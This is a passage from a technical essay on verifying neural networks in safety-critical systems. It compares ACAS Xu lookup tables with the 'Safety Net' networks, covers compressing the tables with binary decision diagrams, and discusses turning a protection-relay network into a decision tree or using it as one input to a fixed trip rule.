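Christensen's team describes the combined system as 100 percent correct on the grid. In service, the system first rounds each measured encounter to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only checked inputs and its behavior between them no longer matters. However, the rounding can cause errors. In the horizontal system, the grid's bearings are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder 21,000 feet away may be up to about 1,650 feet to one side of where the system places it. The original tables reduce such errors by interpolating between grid points.

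The problem is also much smaller than the real one. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each network instead of 53,792. If the networks were again right 99.65 percent of the time, each would need 4.2 million corrections. Even in the compact format the team proposes for later, at 13 bytes per correction, 40 networks would need about 2.2 gigabytes, while the team's reference avionics computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

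The memory savings are also less impressive than they appear, because the team compares its systems with the full ACAS X tables, which need 4 GiB or more but cover a larger problem. A plain list with one byte of advice for each grid point would take 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets and just as correct. Better packing could reduce the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, so a network might still save some space for the vertical system.

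Agreement with a table is useful only if the table is right. The method also needs a finite table, and nobody can list the correct answer for every current waveform a learned relay might receive.

### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compressed the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu exactly. A binary decision diagram is a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which different paths can share the same remaining questions. Its size depends on the order of the questions. For the earlier rule "trip if A and (B or C)", a table has eight rows. A diagram that starts with A needs only three questions, because it stops if A is false and otherwise continues to B, then to C only if B is false. A diagram with the order B, A, C needs four, because the question about A has to appear twice.

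ACAS Xu has five of these tables, one for each previous advisory, and each covers nearly 90 million encounters. The team encoded each encounter as 30 yes-or-no values and used a program to search for a good order for those values, which nearly halved the largest diagram reported, from 902,180 questions to 483,638. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, and all five together take up 11.9 megabytes. The diagrams hold about 200 times as many encounters as Christensen's horizontal Safety Net in roughly two and a half times the space. The team checked the generated program against every table entry and found no differences.

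They also compared five of the 45 small networks from the Reluplex study with the tables. The networks matched 92 to 99 percent of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57 to 70 percent of the turn entries. Julian and colleagues' single large network had done much better on turns. The small networks may have learned from an earlier version of the tables, which would explain some of the gap.

The diagrams also make proofs simpler. To check a property, a program combines the diagram with the conditions that would violate the property and tests whether any encounter satisfies both. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from the Reluplex study this way, and four failed for at least one table. Every counterexample was also present in the original table. One of the failed properties requires a strong right turn advisory when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz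 and colleagues had proved this property for one network, but the tables do not always satisfy it. The failures occur when the previous advisory was already a right turn, so the property may be too strict rather than the table unsafe. Either way, a Safety Net built on these tables would reproduce the same behaviour.

The generated program has about 1.5 million lines, too many for anyone to review by reading. An assessor can get an exact answer to any question that can be written as a condition on the inputs and the advice, but someone still has to think of the question.

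The diagrams store only the best advice, not the score for each option. ACAS Xu needs the scores when it faces several intruders at once and uses them when it adds penalties in flight. Storing just the best option's score would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Christensen's networks also discard the scores, so there is little reason to use a network for one intruder and a finite table. A network is easier to justify if the system needs the scores or if no table exists.

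### Rewriting a network as a tree

Without a table, developers can try to turn the trained network itself into rules. For the miniature relay network in its original form, algebra gives an exact translation:

if M ≥ 2d + 2, trip when M + 2d > 4.625

otherwise, trip when 1.1M + d > 4.3

This is a small decision tree, and its flaw is now easy to see. The second line has no minimum current, so the relay would trip after 4.3 seconds even when no current flows. An engineer could add "and M > 1" to both lines and install the tree instead of the network. Reviewers could then trace each requirement to a line, test its boundaries and object to it, as with any other written rule.

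The translation is short because the network has only two units. For larger networks, developers usually settle for an approximation. They run the network on many inputs and train a decision tree to give the same answers, typically using tests of one variable at a time, such as "is M above 3?"

Such a tree must approximate a sloping boundary with steps. If it replaces the slope in the second line above with steps half a second wide, its trip threshold will be wrong by up to 0.23 times the pickup, or 91 amperes for a pickup of 400. Halving the error takes twice as many steps, and can take 16 times as many when there are five inputs and the boundary slopes in every direction.

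The collision-avoidance work gives an idea of the loss in practice. Julian and colleagues' decision trees disagreed with the table about three times as often as their network did, even though the trees were 40 times the network's size. They trained the trees on the table and not on the network, but the trees and the network were both imitating the same answers. A tree of that size is also no easier to read than a network.

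If the tree replaces the network, developers lose some accuracy but can assess the exact logic that will run. If the network stays in service and the tree only explains it, a reviewer may approve a condition that the network does not follow. For example, the tree might not show the miniature network's false trip if the tree's training examples included no long-lasting healthy load.

### A learned input to a written rule

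Designers can also leave the rule as it is and have a network supply one of its inputs. In "trip if A and (B or C)", A could come from a network that judges whether the current waveform looks like a fault, while B (collapsed voltage) and C (a fault report from the other end) stay the same. The same four tests still achieve full coverage of the rule. But the tester sets A to true or false in each test, so the tests provide no evidence that the network sets A correctly.

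The form of the rule determines how much the network's mistakes matter. If the network misses a fault, the relay does not trip. If the network reports a fault that is not there, the relay trips only if B or C is also true. Suppose the network reports a false fault in 1 of 1,000 disturbances, and B or C is true in 1 of 50. If these events were independent, the relay would trip falsely in 1 of 50,000 disturbances. But a disturbance that makes the voltage collapse probably distorts the current as well, so the true rate could be much higher, up to the network's rate of 1 in 1,000.

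Ruiz Garcia's layout model also supplies an input to a fixed rule, but a wrong output from it only activates an approved setting at the wrong time. An input such as "this object is a missile" nearly determines the decision to fire. The rule "fire at any missile heading for the battery" is easy to read, but a battery that follows it exactly will still shoot down an aircraft that the network has misclassified as a missile.

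Separating the classification from the rule still has practical advantages. Testers can measure the network's errors on labelled examples without involving the rest of the trigger, and investigators can establish whether the rule or its input was at fault. Commanders or engineers can tighten the rule without retraining the network, for instance by requiring a second source of identification. The assessor can also base the network's required reliability on what the rule does with its output, as with Luettig and colleagues' lamp system.
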